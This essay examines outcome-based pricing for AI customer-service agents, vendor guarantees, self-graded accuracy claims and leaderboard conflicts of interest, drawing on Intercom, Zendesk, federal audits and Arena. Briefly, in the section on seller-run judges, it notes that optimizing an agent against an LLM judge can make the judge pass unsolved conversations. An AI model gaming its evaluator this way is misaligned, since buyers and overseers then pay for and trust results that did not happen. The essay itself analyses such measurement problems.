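Intercom confirms that it charges when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over. It recommends that buyers set up rules to make Fin do this. Velasco points out that the buyer pays the same whether a customer closes the window happy or fed up.

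This rule is reasonable because most people don't thank a chatbot, so a vendor that charged only for confirmed resolutions would not be paid for many conversations in which its agent helped. Silence is still weaker evidence of success than a thank-you, and how much weaker depends on the buyer's customers. Someone who asked for the store's opening hours and left probably got the answer, but someone who asked about a late sofa may have left to phone the retailer.

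The cancellation rule corrects some of the errors, even across billing periods, but only if the customer returns to the same conversation. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, the user evidueMaker (2026) asked on Intercom's forum whether anyone had checked how often people emailed or telephoned instead. Nobody in the discussion had a figure. The user had said they were considering building a product to audit these bills, but the gap exists regardless of that interest.

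The rule on handovers is newer. Intercom had charged only for resolutions since 2023, and in March 2026 it widened the unit to "outcomes". In Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), its technology chief explained that Fin now gathers information and takes actions in other systems before passing a case to a person, often because the buyer's own policy requires a human to approve the last step. Fin saves the buyer labor in those cases, but the old price didn't cover that work. Intercom therefore had a fair commercial reason to change what buyers paid for, but it had introduced the model with the promise that they would pay only when the AI resolved the problem.

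The new rule also makes the bill depend on where the buyer entered an instruction. Intercom charges when Fin hands over because of guidance inside a specific procedure, but not when the same handover follows from a rule in the settings for the whole workspace. A retailer that wants a person to approve every refund over $500 could therefore pay $0.99 per case or nothing, depending on where it entered that instruction.

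Intercom says it does not charge if the customer asks for a human agent at any point, but the same page describes an exception that contradicts this. Buyers can have Fin collect information, such as an order number, before it hands the conversation over. If a customer asks for a person and then gives up when Fin requests the order number, Intercom charges for the conversation and records it as resolved.

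In sales conversations, Fin's classification of a prospect can change the price about tenfold. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the buyer's criteria and sends them to a sales call or a trial, and $0.99 when it finds that they don't. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them. Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin sends a qualified prospect to a sign-up page, if the buyer has marked that route as self-serve. Routes the buyer hasn't marked stay at the higher price.

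### A disagreement over nine tickets

One Intercom customer, who posts on the company's forum as bosbeest, objected to the rule about employees stepping in. Bosbeest works for a firm that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums. When a machine breaks, visitors are left queuing and the site loses money. Bosbeest (2025) complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that Fin often gave the firm's customers wrong instructions. If an employee noticed and stepped in at once, Intercom charged for a resolution. To avoid the charge, the employee had to wait until the customer had tried the wrong instructions and asked for a person. During a server outage, the firm paid about a dollar for each customer its employees stepped in quickly to reassure.

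According to bosbeest, Intercom made the rule because it feared that buyers would step in after *correct* answers to avoid the fee. The risk is real, since a buyer saves $0.99 on every success it can reclassify as a failure, so letting the buyer do the counting wouldn't make the count neutral. Another forum member proposed that Intercom cancel the charge whenever an employee steps in, and investigate only the accounts that do this unusually often.

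Over four months, Intercom's staff first recommended better documentation and settings, then partly conceded the point. On May 18, 2025, a support engineer agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment and not be penalized. Three days later, at a company event, the chief product officer announced on a slide that Intercom would no longer charge if an employee replied after Fin.

The customer then opened a second discussion about the statistics. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) reports that Fin took part in 40 tickets over four weeks and that Intercom marked 16 of them as resolved, a rate of 40%. The customer read all 16 and judged that Fin had not solved nine of them. The post mistakenly gives the corrected rate as 12.5%, but seven solved tickets out of 40 is 17.5%.

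Intercom's staff replied that the company had described its billing incorrectly at the event, and that a conversation still counted as a resolution if the person asking got an answer and didn't ask for more help. Intercom's customer found it hard to believe that a slide shown beside the chief product officer was a wording mistake, and suspected that someone in leadership had overruled the change. Intercom apologized and called it a mistake. The forum posts don't settle which account is right. Intercom's billing rules of November 2026 still include the charge.

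If Intercom charged for all 16 tickets, the customer paid $15.84 for seven solved problems, or $2.26 each instead of $0.99. This is one small account, and the person who judged the tickets also paid the bill and was already annoyed. Even if the 16 tickets were a random sample and every judgment was correct, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. Questions about broken photo booths are also harder to answer than questions about opening hours.

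Other users reported much better results. In the 2026 discussion started by evidueMaker, one user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin's resolutions several times and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the customer ignored or disliked, which the user called a cost of doing business. A second user, who had worked with several companies' Fin accounts, had occasionally seen Fin count a conversation as a success while the customer was clearly stuck, and blamed the settings. These reports are informal too, but they suggest that the error rate varies a great deal between accounts, so a buyer can't rely on the rate found in another account.

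Buyers can check their own conversations. A later contributor to bosbeest's *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* described a way to do this in about 15 minutes, by exporting a month of conversations and counting those in which an employee replied after Fin's last answer. The contributor, who had built a small tool to automate this recount, complained that no invoice listed the individual conversations. By November 2026, Intercom's help page explained how to open every charged conversation from a performance dashboard. In the small model, this raises *k* only for buyers who check.

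### Zendesk's wait and its automated check

Zendesk, an older seller of customer service software, had a similar dispute a year earlier, when it announced new charges in Shawna11's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024). Zendesk's customers looked at the trial counts and protested. One found that about 60% of the "automated resolutions" were conversations that the person seeking help had left. Another expected a bill for 2,100 resolutions when only 401 people had confirmed that the answer solved their problem. Zendesk's staff acknowledged that the system was counting some conversations in which the bot had not understood the question, and said they were correcting this. The customers who complained were facing higher bills, so their figures probably come from the worst-affected accounts.

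Under Zendesk's current rules, which date from May 18, 2026, the company waits 72 hours after the AI agent's answer. If the customer hasn't asked for anything more, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If it did, Zendesk calls the conversation a *verified resolution*, and if not, a *contained resolution*. A conversation that a person had to finish is an *assisted escalation*. Only verified resolutions count against the buyer's allowance, and Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) confirms that the company bills for nothing else.

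On paper, this is stricter than Intercom's rule, because Zendesk waits three times as long and requires more than a customer's silence. Under its previous rules, described in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk evaluated chats with its more advanced agents only two hours after the first message unless the buyer chose a longer period. A customer who tried the suggested repair that evening would have discovered that it didn't work only after the evaluation.

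The same reform moved the dashboard statistics in the opposite direction from the bill. Until May 2026, the automated resolution rate on Zendesk's dashboard was the number of verified resolutions divided by all conversations. Since then, Zendesk has also counted contained resolutions in the numerator, although its own check did not confirm them as solved. Suppose the retailer has 100 conversations, of which 40 are verified, 15 contained, 25 escalated and 20 too trivial to count as help. Its rate was 40% under the old formula and is 55% under the new one.

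Zendesk announced that the rate might rise, explained why, and recalculated up to two years of history to keep the dashboard's trend consistent. Nobody pays Zendesk more because of the change, but rates like this are also used in presentations and in other companies' contracts. If the retailer had recorded a baseline of 40% in April and promised its optimization vendor $10,000 for each point gained on this dashboard, it would have owed $150,000 in June because the formula had changed.

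Zendesk observes that definitions of a resolution vary wildly across the market. Buyers therefore cannot directly compare the 67% average resolution rate that Intercom reported for Fin in March 2026 with a rate from a Zendesk dashboard. Prices are hard to compare for the same reason. A vendor that charges more per resolution but counts fewer doubtful ones may cost less per problem solved.

### When the seller runs the judge

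Velasco calls the vendor in these contracts a referee on the payroll, since it is paid for certifying that the result happened. Zendesk has added a language model as a second check, but the seller runs that check too. The older help article said that "our LLM" did the verification.

The check still leaves the buyer clearly better off than paying for silence alone. Suppose that 1,000 customers stop replying after an answer and that the agent solved 700 of their problems. A vendor that charged for silence alone would bill all 1,000 conversations. If the vendor can bill only for conversations that a judge also passes, and the judge passes 95% of the solved ones and 20% of the unsolved ones, the vendor bills 665 solved and 60 unsolved conversations, or 725 in all. The judge has removed 240 of the 300 failures from the bill.

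But the seller chooses how strict the judge is. If it rewrites the instructions so that the judge passes 98% of the solved conversations and 40% of the unsolved ones, it bills for 806 conversations. Revenue rises by 11%, and the share of billed conversations that the agent didn't solve rises from 8% to 15%. The seller might have a respectable reason for the change, such as complaints from its engineers that the judge was failing good answers. The company pays attention to those complaints because each wrongly failed answer costs it money, while a wrongly passed answer costs only the buyer. Optimizing an agent against its judge, as in Wahi's and Zhou's experiments, could lead the judge to pass even more unsolved conversations without any change to the instructions.

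A judge that reads only the conversation also has no evidence of what happened afterwards. In October 2026, a contributor to evidueMaker's discussion gave the example of an agent that promises a refund, where the customer leaves happy and the transcript looks perfect whether or not the refund went through. The contributor suggested comparing such conversations with the payment records. For the retailer, the equivalent check would be whether the replacement sofa has a delivery date. Another contributor described how to match Fin's resolved conversations with emails and calls from the same customers within 72 hours and within seven days, then read a sample to exclude customers who had a new problem. Both checks use records that the vendor cannot reach and that changes to the judge's instructions cannot alter.

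The buyer can also test the judge directly with a back-check. This became easier in May 2026, when Zendesk introduced a table listing the tickets it had counted as automated resolutions (Zendesk, 2026). If the retailer read a random 200 of its billed conversations, it should find about 17 unsolved ones under the strict judge in the example and about 30 under the lenient one, a difference large enough to notice most of the time. The check takes someone a few days, which a company with 10,000 resolutions a month can justify. A company with 16 can read them all, as bosbeest did, but it has little bargaining power when it finds nine that it disputes.

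How well the seller's judge works as a check depends on what the buyer can do about its mistakes. The seller has a reason to keep the judge accurate if the buyer can see each verdict, dispute it and get its money back. If the buyer can only see the verdicts, they mainly serve to explain the bill. Competition helps somewhat, since Zendesk and Intercom both lose customers who feel cheated, but buyers can only leave over errors they discover.

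### Fees set as a share of the savings

A resolution is at least an event that people can look up, but savings have to be estimated, because they are the difference between what the buyer paid and what it would have paid otherwise. Several companies that cut computing costs base their fees on savings. Koritsu AI's *FinOps* offer, for example, has no upfront cost and a fee tied to the cloud savings that the company finds and implements.

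Fivo does the same for language models. The client sends its requests through Fivo's service, and Fivo charges a percentage of the savings, measured against what the client would have paid by going directly to the model provider. The amount actually paid is fairly safe from manipulation because it appears on a bill. The amount the client would have paid needs more care. Suppose the retailer's requests would cost $100,000 at list prices but $80,000 with its negotiated discount, and an optimizer brings the cost down to $50,000. Measured from list prices, the saving is $50,000 and a 20% fee is $10,000. Measured from the retailer's own price, the saving is $30,000 and the fee should be $6,000.

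Fivo treats its techniques as proprietary and discloses its methodology only under a confidentiality agreement. A client must therefore sign the agreement before it can judge the baseline. It can then check the calculations, but it cannot discuss the method with other clients.

These fees also recreate the teachers' problem, because cost is much easier to measure than quality. The easiest way to cut a model bill is often to use a weaker model or send it less text. Fivo's *Cut Your LLM Bill* reports that quality stayed within 10% of the original, in either direction, in most of Fivo's tests. That might be acceptable for sorting tickets. For an agent that approves refunds, a 10% drop in quality could cost the client more than it saves on computing, and the optimizer would still charge the same fee. Fivo offers a free month if costs fall by less than half, which gives the client some protection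 against small savings. To protect itself against a loss of quality, the client would need its own way to measure it.

Another design pays the vendor for identifying savings, even if the client never achieves them. The seller of a one-week AI cost review on AWS Marketplace halves its fee unless it identifies annual savings of at least twice that fee. Suppose the fee is $10,000, so the threshold is $20,000, and the client spends $36,000 a year on AI. The reviewer finds that reusing stored prompts would save 30% of the bill, and that switching to a smaller model would also save 30%. Added together, these come to $21,600, and the reviewer keeps the full fee. But the second saving applies to a bill that the first has already reduced, so doing both would save only $18,360, which is below the threshold.

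The baseline problem also arises when consultants negotiate AI contracts. Redress Compliance charges either a fixed fee or 25% of what it saves the client. Suppose a software company quotes $1.2 million, the client could have bargained that down to $1.05 million on its own, and a consultant gets it to $1 million. If the contract counts savings from the first quote, the consultant earns 25% of $200,000, or $50,000. But the consultant saved the client only $50,000 more than the client would have saved alone, so the fee takes the whole benefit. Sellers also know that buyers bargain, and a high first quote can inflate the measured savings. A client that expects to negotiate well on its own would do better with the fixed fee.

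None of these companies charges for making an AI system more accurate. The retailer's contract in this example, which sets a price for every point of improvement, combines features of real contracts, but no AI tuning vendor appears to have published such terms. Such contracts may exist privately, since Salesforce has offered custom deals based on extra revenue. Or vendors and buyers may avoid them because the measurement is easy to dispute. With a model bill, both sides have at least one number from outside the vendor, and with a resolved conversation, they have a transcript they can read together. For a gain in quality, the vendor would usually have to supply the test, the baseline and the score.

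## Guarantees and performance claims that the vendor grades itself

Some vendors guarantee a level of performance, which needs no baseline, and pay the customer if they miss it. The vendor's risk of having to pay depends on the threshold, the metric, which customers and cases qualify, and who measures the result. If a vendor offers the furniture retailer "60% resolved or your money back", the retailer can't tell how hard that promise is to keep until it knows all of these.

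### Intercom's million-dollar guarantee

Intercom, which the Irish business agency Enterprise Ireland now lists as Fin, after its agent, advertises a "Fin Million Dollar Guarantee" that combines two very different offers. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* describes both. The first is a refund for dissatisfied new customers, who must request it within 90 days and after at least 250 paid conversations. The customer judges the result under this offer, because only the customer can decide whether it is satisfied.

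Most customers would get back much less than the name suggests, because Intercom refunds only what they have spent on Fin. A customer that has paid for 250 outcomes at $0.99 each gets back $247.50. A customer would need about 337,000 paid outcomes a month for three months to get back the full $1 million. Intercom promises "no questions asked", but the legal terms in its *Fin Guarantee* (2025) allow it to reject requests it finds were made in bad faith and to withdraw the offer at any time.

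The second offer is for companies with more than 250,000 conversations a month. If one joins the "Success Program" and Fin doesn't reach a 65% resolution rate, Intercom pays $1 million. At list price, a customer of the minimum size with a 65% resolution rate pays about $161,000 a month (250,000 × 65% × $0.99), so the payment equals about six months of fees. For a customer four times as large, it equals less than seven weeks.

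The threshold is well below the latest average that Fin reports, which is 76% across more than 12,000 customers. But that average has risen quickly from 67% in March 2026 and from 54% on an older version of Intercom's website, which cites a ranking from winter 2025. The same promise would have been far riskier when the average was 54%. If large customers' rates followed a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), about 86% of those customers would miss the threshold at an average of 54%, 42% at 67%, and 14% at 76%.

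On these assumptions, the guarantee now costs Intercom about $140,000 per enrolled customer on average. A customer of the minimum size with a 76% resolution rate pays about $2.3 million a year, so the guarantee is equivalent to a 6% discount in the first year. The real cost could be higher, because an average over 12,000 companies may not apply to the largest ones. Fin's guarantee page quotes a vice president of Lightspeed, a payments and retail software company, as saying that Fin resolves "up to 65%" of conversations. A customer like that could easily fall above or below the guarantee's threshold.

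Intercom's public legal terms cover the refund but not the 65% threshold or the million-dollar payment. Customers who enroll may well sign separate terms, but a buyer comparing vendors can't see how long Fin has to reach 65%. The length of that period can determine whether Fin succeeds. Suppose Fin's true rate at one company is 63%, and the monthly figure varies around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. Fin would almost certainly miss 65% if its rate were measured over a whole year. If reaching 65% in any one month were enough, it would succeed within the year about 87% of the time.

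Intercom also doesn't specify on its public pages which conversations count. If Fin joins 180,000 of a customer's 250,000 conversations and resolves 126,000, its resolution rate is 70% of the conversations it joined but about 50% of the total. Intercom doesn't name anyone else who would measure the rate. If it uses its own billing count, a person who leaves without asking for more help counts as a success here too.

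As with tiered fees, conversations that may not count as resolved matter most when the rate is close to the threshold. If the contract measures a single month and the rate is 64.9%, another 250 resolutions would save Intercom $1 million. That is $4,000 per resolution, on top of the usual $0.99 fee. Nothing suggests that Intercom has changed a count for this reason.

Customers have the opposite incentive, because a company whose rate is 66% could earn $1 million by sending Fin more questions it can't answer. Intercom therefore has good reasons to restrict who can join and to keep control of the count. Its unpopular rule that a resolution still counts if an employee steps in also blocks one way for customers to lower the rate.

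### Fini's 90% promise

Fini, a competitor, waives or refunds its subscription fees for the first 90 days if its agent misses certain benchmarks. In *The Fini 90-Day Money-Back Guarantee*, Singla, a co-founder, promises "no fine print" but gives the required resolution rate as 80% in two places and 90% in another. Fini's formal terms (2025) set the rate at 90% of "eligible queries". They also require that customers rate the AI more highly than the human agents and that the average first response take no more than 30 seconds.

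The terms list three benchmarks the agent can miss, but they don't make clear whether one miss is enough for a refund or whether the agent must miss all three. If the agent has an independent 20% chance of missing each benchmark, it misses at least one 49% of the time, but all three less than 1% of the time. Fini is taking a serious risk if one miss is enough, but it will almost never pay if all three are required, since an AI agent can usually reply within 30 seconds even if the reply is useless.

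A 90% resolution rate is ambitious, since the two customers Singla cites as proof have rates of 88% and "over 70%". These figures may not be comparable with the 90% benchmark, because Fini excludes "highly manual cases" such as fraud reviews and legal escalations from the guarantee. If 20,000 of the retailer's 100,000 tickets fall into that group and Fini resolves 72,000 of the rest, it has resolved 90% of eligible tickets and 72% of all tickets.

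Excluding fraud reviews is reasonable, since few companies would want an AI agent to settle them alone. The risk to the buyer is that other cases might also be called highly manual. If Fini classifies a ticket after its agent has failed to resolve it, the exclusion can raise the rate, just as removing failed cases from a test would. A buyer could prevent this by agreeing with Fini on a list of excluded ticket types before the 90 days start.

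Fini also requires at least 100,000 AI-handled interactions during the 90 days, "for statistically valid benchmarking". That is far more than necessary, since 10,000 randomly chosen interactions would give a margin of error of about 0.6 points on a 90% rate. The guarantee is for companies with at least a million tickets a year, and a company with exactly a million would have to send about 40% of its tickets to the agent during the 90 days to qualify. A buyer that sees bad answers in the second week and cuts back could therefore lose its right to a refund.

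Singla tells buyers they can follow all the metrics in their Fini dashboard. Response times are easy to check against the buyer's own ticketing system, but resolution rates are not.

### When a guarantee is evidence of quality

A guarantee can be a good reason to trust a vendor. The vendor usually knows better than the buyer how well its product works, and a bad vendor would have to pay out more often. A guarantee can therefore be what economists call a *signal*, an action that reveals quality because it costs a bad seller more than a good one.

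Say a contract earns the vendor $400,000 before any payout, and the vendor must pay $1 million if its product misses the threshold. A good vendor misses with 10% of its customers and a bad one with 60%. With the guarantee, the good vendor still earns an average of $300,000 per contract, while the bad vendor loses $200,000. Only the good vendor can afford the guarantee as long as the payout is between about $667,000 and $4 million. Both vendors can afford a smaller payout, and neither can afford a larger one.

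The argument assumes that a vendor pays whenever its product falls short. If the bad vendor counts so generously that it records a shortfall for only 20% of its customers, it earns $200,000 per contract and can offer the same guarantee as the good vendor. The result is the same if it counts honestly but only a third of the customers entitled to a payment claim it. A very low threshold doesn't help the buyer either, since the bad vendor can meet it without cheating.

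Refunds are a weaker signal because the vendor risks less. Suppose a vendor charges $300,000 and spends $60,000 on serving each customer. Even if it refunds 60% of its customers in full, it earns an average of $60,000 from each one. A bad vendor could gain from offering refunds if the offer attracted customers who would otherwise have stayed away. The refund also doesn't cover the three months the buyer spent setting up a product that doesn't work. Credits, which Cognition promises under its guarantee for Devin, can cost the vendor even less than a refund, and they are useful only to a customer that keeps using the product.

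Under Intercom's refund offer, the customer decides whether to claim the money, but Intercom risks only the fees it has collected. The million-dollar offer puts more money at risk, but Intercom apparently measures the results itself. A buyer can reasonably take either offer as some evidence that Intercom expects Fin to do well, but not as an estimate of how many problems Fin will solve for the buyer's own customers.

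### Guaranteed energy savings

The US government has decades of experience with vendors that guarantee a gain and then measure it. Under an *energy savings performance contract*, a company pays for improvements to a federal building, such as new lighting or boilers. The agency repays the company from its utility savings over as long as 25 years. The company guarantees a level of savings each year and receives less if the savings fall short. It also measures the savings, following a plan that it and the agency agreed on.

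The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these contracts in *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015). Across six years of reports, companies reported about 106% of the cost savings they had guaranteed, and only about 6% of the reports showed a shortfall. Much of the surplus was built into the contracts, because companies generally guaranteed only about 95% of the savings they expected, so a project that performed exactly as forecast would report about 105% of its guarantee.

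GAO then examined 20 projects, which it chose for variety rather than at random. Nineteen had reportedly met their guarantees, but the reports for 14 included savings that had not occurred. For example, the Air Force had removed equipment from a sewer project, but the contractor kept reporting the $104,000 a year that the equipment would have saved. This was about 40% of the project's reported savings.

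The contracts generally didn't require contractors to deduct savings lost through an agency's own decisions, such as closing a building or changing its heating hours. Contractors reasonably don't want to bear risks they can't control, but their reports then overstate what the agency has saved. GAO did not calculate the net effect, and some equipment performed better than expected.

The contracts also fix future energy prices in advance. At one Department of Energy project, gas was much cheaper than the contract assumed, so the real savings were $147,000 lower than reported, a difference of 44%. Such errors can also favor the agency. An earlier study that used actual prices found that 16 of 22 projects had saved more than the contractors reported.

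The Department of Energy objected to the term "actual savings". It argued that the term should mean whatever the contractor measures under the agreed plan, and that tracking the effect of prices would be costly and bring little benefit. That definition is a sensible way to settle a bill, but it doesn't tell the agency whether the project pays for itself. An AI vendor could make the same argument if the retailer stopped selling lamps, whose buyers ask easy questions. The vendor might want to count the lamp conversations its agent would have resolved.

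Agencies were supposed to watch the contractors take measurements. GAO found that officials had watched all the measurements at nine of the 20 projects, some at four and none at seven. Some officials didn't know this was their job, and others thought it was unnecessary.

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages many federal buildings. A later audit by its inspector general, *PBS's $1.7 Billion Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2020), examined seven GSA projects and found that contractors' reports directly conflicted with other records. In Los Angeles, the contractor reported no shortfall for three years, while GSA's energy database showed a shortfall of more than $539,000. GSA paid in full without investigating which figure was right. In Maryland, utility bills showed savings $106,586 below the guarantee, and GSA paid in full there too.

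The Los Angeles contractor also installed hand dryers, which GSA expected to save more than $69,000 a year, mainly on paper towels. But the towels stayed in the bathrooms, and GSA never checked whether people used fewer of them.

GSA agreed with the auditors' recommendations, and the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* later concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action. But the same office's *PBS Should Improve Its Oversight of the Energy Savings Performance Contract* (2025) found similar problems at ten buildings in Texas and Louisiana, where GSA had not properly verified the contractor's baseline measurements. In Louisiana, government employees escorted the people taking the measurements and signed the forms, but those the auditors interviewed had not checked the meter readings. In Texas, employees of a maintenance contractor signed as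 government witnesses, and one of them had not been present.

GSA agreed to fix the witnessing. It is probably too late for the old lights, because nobody can measure their consumption once the contractor has replaced them. Similarly, a retailer that deletes its old AI agent when the new one arrives can no longer measure how the old one performed.

### Medicare's randomized test

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, tested promised savings with a much stronger design. Disease management companies employ nurses who phone people with chronic illnesses to try to keep them out of the hospital. A 2003 law required a test of such programs, and eight companies launched them in different regions in 2005 and 2006 under a pilot called Medicare Health Support. The companies received monthly fees but could lose part of the money if they missed their savings targets.

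The government hired a research institute, RTI International, to measure the savings, so the companies did not measure their own. *Evaluation of Phase I of the Medicare Health Support Pilot Program* (McCall, Cromwell and colleagues, 2008) describes how the government identified 30,000 eligible patients in each region and randomly assigned about two-thirds to the company and the rest to a comparison group. RTI then compared the two groups, counting every patient assigned to a company, including those who refused its calls.

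Counting the patients who refused made a big difference, because those who took part were already healthier. Their risk scores, which predict medical costs, were 20% to 40% lower than those of patients who never took part. Suppose a program does nothing, and 80 of every 100 patients take part and cost $1,000 a month each, while the other 20 cost $1,500 each. Comparing the two sets of patients would show a saving of $500 a month per patient. With random assignment, the company's group and the comparison group would each cost $1,100 per patient on average, so the saving would be zero.

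The design also protected the result when the companies influenced which patients qualified. After a year, Medicare offered the companies more patients, and they asked for people with heart failure first because they expected to do better financially with those patients. If the companies had graded themselves, this choice alone could have improved their figures. But Medicare divided the new patients at random too, so the comparison group contained the same kinds of people.

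One flaw in the test was that the two groups, though alike when Medicare assigned them, unexpectedly diverged in cost before the programs began. Medicare adjusted the figures to allow for the gap. e-CareManagement, a blog about the industry, argued that the randomization had not worked and called for Medicare to publish the full adjustment method. The request was reasonable, especially since Medicare had money at stake in the result and had hired the evaluator.

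In January 2008, Medicare announced that the pilot would end after its planned three years. Lewis noted in *The CMS Announcement Of Medicare Health Support Program Cancellation* that Medicare had cut the required savings from 5% to zero only weeks earlier. The companies seemed unlikely to meet even that target, and three of the eight had already asked to leave early. Healthways, one of the remaining companies, replied that more than 300 doctors, group practices and health systems wanted the pilot to continue, according to Fierce Healthcare's *MDs fight to keep Medicare pilot program*. Their support may show that the service was popular, but it isn't evidence of savings.

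*Results of the Medicare Health Support Disease-Management Pilot Program* (McCall and Cromwell, 2011) reports the pilot's final results, and Global Family Doctor's *Nurse-based telephone disease management trial showed little benefit* quotes the main findings. Only 14 of 40 comparisons showed a significant improvement in the care patients received. The companies had collected $400 million in fees, and Medicare had no demonstrable savings.

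The energy contractors might still have passed a similar test, since an efficient light bulb uses less electricity, while a nurse's phone call may change nothing. AI agents probably fall in between. They answer many customers' questions, but some of those customers would have found the answer on the website anyway.

### Accuracy claims with no payout

A vendor that advertises an accuracy figure without guaranteeing it doesn't have to pay customers if the figure is wrong. The claim is therefore a poor signal of quality, since a bad vendor can make it as easily as a good one, at least until customers find out or a regulator steps in.

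Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text. The company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". The National Law Review reported that the FTC relied on independent tests that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. The FTC also disputed Workado's claim that it had developed the tool using material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

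Workado had claimed accuracy for all types of text, so a good score on one type wouldn't have been enough to support the claim. The company settled, so no court weighed its evidence against the FTC's. The FTC made the order final after considering two public comments. Under the order, Workado may advertise accuracy only if it has competent and reliable evidence. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Workado must also keep its test data, notify customers and report to the FTC every year for four years.

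In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a *hallucination* is something the AI made up. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

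Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The settlement did not establish the true rate. Pieces paid no money, but Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the settlement imposed stricter requirements on its future marketing. These include disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

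An error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. If the company counts errors per summary and finds none, it needs to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate is that low. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. Software could check them much faster, but if it missed half of the severe errors, the reported rate would be half the true one. Counting errors per sentence instead of per summary would also make the rate look ten times lower if each summary had ten sentences and each error affected only one of them.

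## Testing companies whose customers are the companies they test

A hospital that doubted Pieces's error rate would have wanted a figure from another source. For general-purpose AI, several companies provide outside figures by testing many developers' models and publishing a ranking. No contract pays these companies more for a higher score. But many of them sell services to the developers they rank, and a developer that dislikes its position can buy from another company instead.

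Suppose the furniture retailer is choosing a model for its support agent and looks up a public ranking. The company that runs the ranking earns $2 million a year from one of the developers it ranks. It can favor that customer without falsifying anything, by letting it try out more versions of a model before one goes public or by settling a doubtful question of method in its favor.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

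Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and runs the best-known ranking of this kind. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. When visitors choose a model by name, their votes don't count toward the ranking, according to LMArena.

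Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. The method gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in 75% of votes. Arena chooses the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. Two models can be compared even if they were never paired, as long as they share opponents. The published scores work like chess ratings. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

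Because voting is blind, voters can't knowingly favor Arena's customers. But Arena still decides which models appear and how often, how many versions a developer may test, when to retire a model, and how votes become scores.

### What Arena sells

In September 2025, LMArena launched a paid service called AI Evaluations. It described the service as detailed analysis of a model's strengths and weaknesses based on visitors' feedback, with samples of that feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with.

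Arena's annualized sales were $30 million in December 2025 and had passed $100 million by June 2026, as its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months*. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), customers pay for what they use, and Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that sell human feedback for training. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

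Customers that pay by use have quick leverage because they can stop next month, while dissatisfied subscribers usually have to wait for the renewal date. If one developer accounted for a hypothetical 15% of Arena's revenue, its departure would cost Arena $1.25 million a month. Arena's announcements don't break down revenue by customer, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one customer.

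The description of TechCrunch's podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raised the question of whether Arena has a conflict of interest because it takes money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It does under the National Academies' definition, regardless of how it manages the conflict. When Arena, then called LMArena, launched the paid service, it promised to evaluate every model with the same method, keep the leaderboard free and reserve a sizable share of the comparisons for publicly available and open-source models.

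A promise to use the same method for everyone doesn't help much when the method itself is in question. In September 2026, Arena changed its score for "steerability", part of a newer ranking of AI agents. The old score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, while the new one also credits being right the first time. The change is sensible, since a model that makes no mistakes shouldn't score lower than one that makes them and recovers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* adds that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score didn't reflect this advantage. The change therefore probably helped the leading developers, some of which are Arena's customers.

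Nothing suggests a commercial motive, and Arena explained the change publicly and promised to release recalculated scores. But outsiders would not know if Arena had considered and dropped an equally sensible change that would have hurt a large customer. Arena has more of these choices to make in the agent ranking than in a simple vote. Since October 2026, for example, an LLM judge has decided which failed computer commands were the agent's fault.

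### Testing in private and publishing the best

The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns a period before it sold anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed data on about 2 million battles, Arena's term for its paired comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and explained that the project grew out of their experience submitting models to Arena, where one of Cohere's seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

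They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models running under code names. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for images. Arena published only the score of the model that a developer went on to release, so a developer could test many versions and choose the one that scored highest.

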